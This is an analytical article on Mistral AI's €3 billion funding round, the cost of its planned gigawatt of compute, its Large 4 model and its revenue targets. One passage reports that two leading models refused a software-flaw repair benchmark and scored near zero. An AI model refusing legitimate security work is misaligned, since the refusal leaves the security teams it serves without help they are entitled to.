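On September 8, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion by selling new shares. Samsung Electronics led the round, and its co-leads were PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. The valuation was more than €21 billion including the new cash, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

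The other new investors were Advent, BlackRock funds and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. ASML and Nvidia invested again. Mistral did not name Microsoft, which already had a stake, among the participants. Samsung makes memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities, so like Nvidia it could benefit as a supplier if Mistral builds more computing capacity.

Mistral called this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. In *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, Landauro and Howcroft of Reuters report a narrower claim that covers only privately owned firms. Mistral was still worth far less than its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

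According to Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI*, the valuation had nearly doubled from €11.7 billion a year earlier. The new figure includes the €3 billion that investors had just paid in. Without it, the company was worth about €18 billion, so the existing shares had gained only about 54%.

Mistral planned to spend the money on frontier research, computing capacity for training, other infrastructure, and growth in Europe and abroad. It did not say how much it would spend on each. Two weeks before the round, Mistral (2026) had announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, so some of that growth may be in the Middle East.

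### What a gigawatt would cost

Dividing the $830 million March loan by the Essonne site's 44 MW gives a price of roughly $19 million per megawatt, or about $19 billion for 1 GW.

This figure is probably too low even for the GPUs. The 44 MW also powers older GPUs that Mistral did not buy with the loan, and the loan may not have covered the full price of the new ones. If 70% of the power at future sites went to GPU racks, 1 GW would run about 420,000 GPUs of the new type. At $60,000 each, the loan amount per GPU, they would cost about $25 billion.

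| Basis of the estimate | What it covers | Cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| March loan, divided by the site's 44 MW | Mainly GPUs | $19 billion |
| March loan per GPU, with 70% of the power going to GPU racks | Mainly GPUs | $25 billion |
| Mistral's €4 billion programme, if it pays for 200 MW | Computing infrastructure in France and Sweden | $23 billion |
| Mensch's estimate to the French parliament | AI computing over five years | $50 billion |

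w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* converts the €4 billion in the third row to $4.6 billion.

The two estimates based on the loan leave out most of the cost of buildings, transformers and cooling, whether Mistral pays for them directly or through rent. They also leave out interest and most running costs. Electricity alone would cost about €530 million a year at full power, assuming €60 per megawatt-hour. By 2030, Mistral would have to start replacing the GPUs it installed in 2025.

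Mistral had raised about €5.8 billion from shareholders since 2023. The March loan brings the total to about $7.4 billion, which is 39% of the lowest estimate and 15% of the highest. Mistral had already spent part of this money, and it also has to pay for research. At Mensch's price, the new €3 billion would buy only about 70 MW.

Mistral could build much more capacity with loans. If banks covered 70% of the cost, €3 billion would pay for about 230 MW, slightly more than Mistral's target for the end of 2027, but would leave nothing for research. For a full gigawatt, Mistral would still have to provide $15 billion itself.

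The banks would also want to see customers. At Mensch's price, 200 MW costs $2 billion a year. To cover half of that, the five ECU buyers would each have to pay $200 million a year, a very large bill for a company like Amadeus. Mistral therefore needs many more ECU buyers, even with Microsoft as a customer.

The 200 MW target looks difficult but possible. Mistral would then have to increase its capacity by 71% a year for three years to reach 1 GW by the end of 2030, which would take money and customers it did not yet have. It promised only "up to" 1 GW, so a much smaller total would still be consistent with its promise.

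### Research or hosting?

Some French commentators thought Mistral was giving up on leading AI research. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* describes the company as clearly outdistanced in language models and suggests it might find its market elsewhere. Developpez.com's *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* argues that a lack of computing power and money turned Mistral from a direct rival of OpenAI into a specialist in European sovereignty. The title of FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) says the company is changing its line of business.

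In its September statement, Mistral called frontier research the "foundation" of its infrastructure and products, and its spending supports this. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry in May that the company was spending 1 billion, presumably euros, on research and development in 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. That is probably more than Mistral's revenue for the year. French Tech Journal mocked the gloomy reaction to the August plans and argued that the frontier "isn't the whole game".

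Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, its most capable model, on October 6. It released the weights later that month, as Euronews reported in *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Training a model with a trillion weights from scratch suggests that Mistral was not leaving research for hosting.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (2026) takes each of the 3,800 to be a unit with two GPUs, which would double the total. Mistral's wording fits better with what is known about the Essonne site. 3,800 GPUs would fill about 53 racks and use about 6 MW, close to the estimate of 4,200 GB200s there. If so, Mistral trained its largest model on about a fifth of the 18,000 GPUs it had announced in 2025, which leaves capacity for customers.

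The results support both sides of the argument. Large 4 beat the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max on a combined index of programming tests, but was well behind leading American models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a blind comparison that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional reviewers rated the programming work of five models from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 4.22, Large 4 scored 3.74 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.40. If those ratings are typical, then two months after Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, customers had less reason to choose it for programming.

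Large 4 did best in cybersecurity, where it scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored near zero because they refused to do the task, so the ranking is a poor measure of how capable they are. The ranking still matters to a security team that needs the work done, and such a team can run Large 4 on its own machines under its own rules.

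Research and hosting can also support each other. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces computation, but a server still has to keep all one trillion in memory. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 GB, more than twelve H100s have combined. Many companies that are free to download the model will find it easier to rent access, and Mistral promised a European service that it would run end to end, independently of other digital providers. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) makes a similar point about staff, since a company that trains models faces the same problems as the customers who rent its machines.

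Mistral also needed hosting technology to train Large 4. The model learned partly by trial and error, making tens of thousands of attempts at tasks in parallel, some of them in sandboxes. It is unclear whether Mistral used Koyeb's software for these.

Mistral's model and cloud businesses still compete for money and GPUs. FrenchWeb says the company's next challenge is to make its activities work together without taking on the difficulties of all of them. If an ECU customer is guaranteed a rack, Mistral's researchers have to wait or the company has to buy another. Large 4 shows that research had not stopped by October, but supporting both businesses will be harder once Microsoft and the ECU buyers start using the capacity they have reserved.

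### Revenue and the $1 billion target

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Reuters in September that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, according to Channel Insider. The target is based on the pace of sales in December, so Mistral could meet it while earning only about two-thirds of $1 billion over the year.

At the start of the year, Mistral reported annualised revenue of more than $400 million. It does not appear to have published a newer figure by early December, or to have said whether it had reached its $1 billion target. If sales grew steadily from the start of the year to the target, annualised revenue would have been about $780 million in September.

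The advance sales may add little revenue in 2026. A company normally records revenue as it delivers the service, so a €50 million ECU contract adds nothing until the customer can use the machines, and then about €10 million a year. But some companies include signed contracts in annual recurring revenue before the service starts. Mistral has not said whether it does this. If it does, ECUs could help it reach the target well before they bring in any revenue.

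Companies can also grow quickly in this market without building data centres. Cohere has built none, and Asplund puts its annual recurring revenue at $240 million, up 287% in a year. Mistral's target would mean growth of about 150% from January.

At Mensch's price, the gigawatt of capacity that Mistral plans would cost $10 billion a year, ten times its revenue target for 2026. To have annualised revenue of $10 billion by the end of 2030, Mistral would have to meet that target on time and then increase its revenue by about 78% a year for four years.
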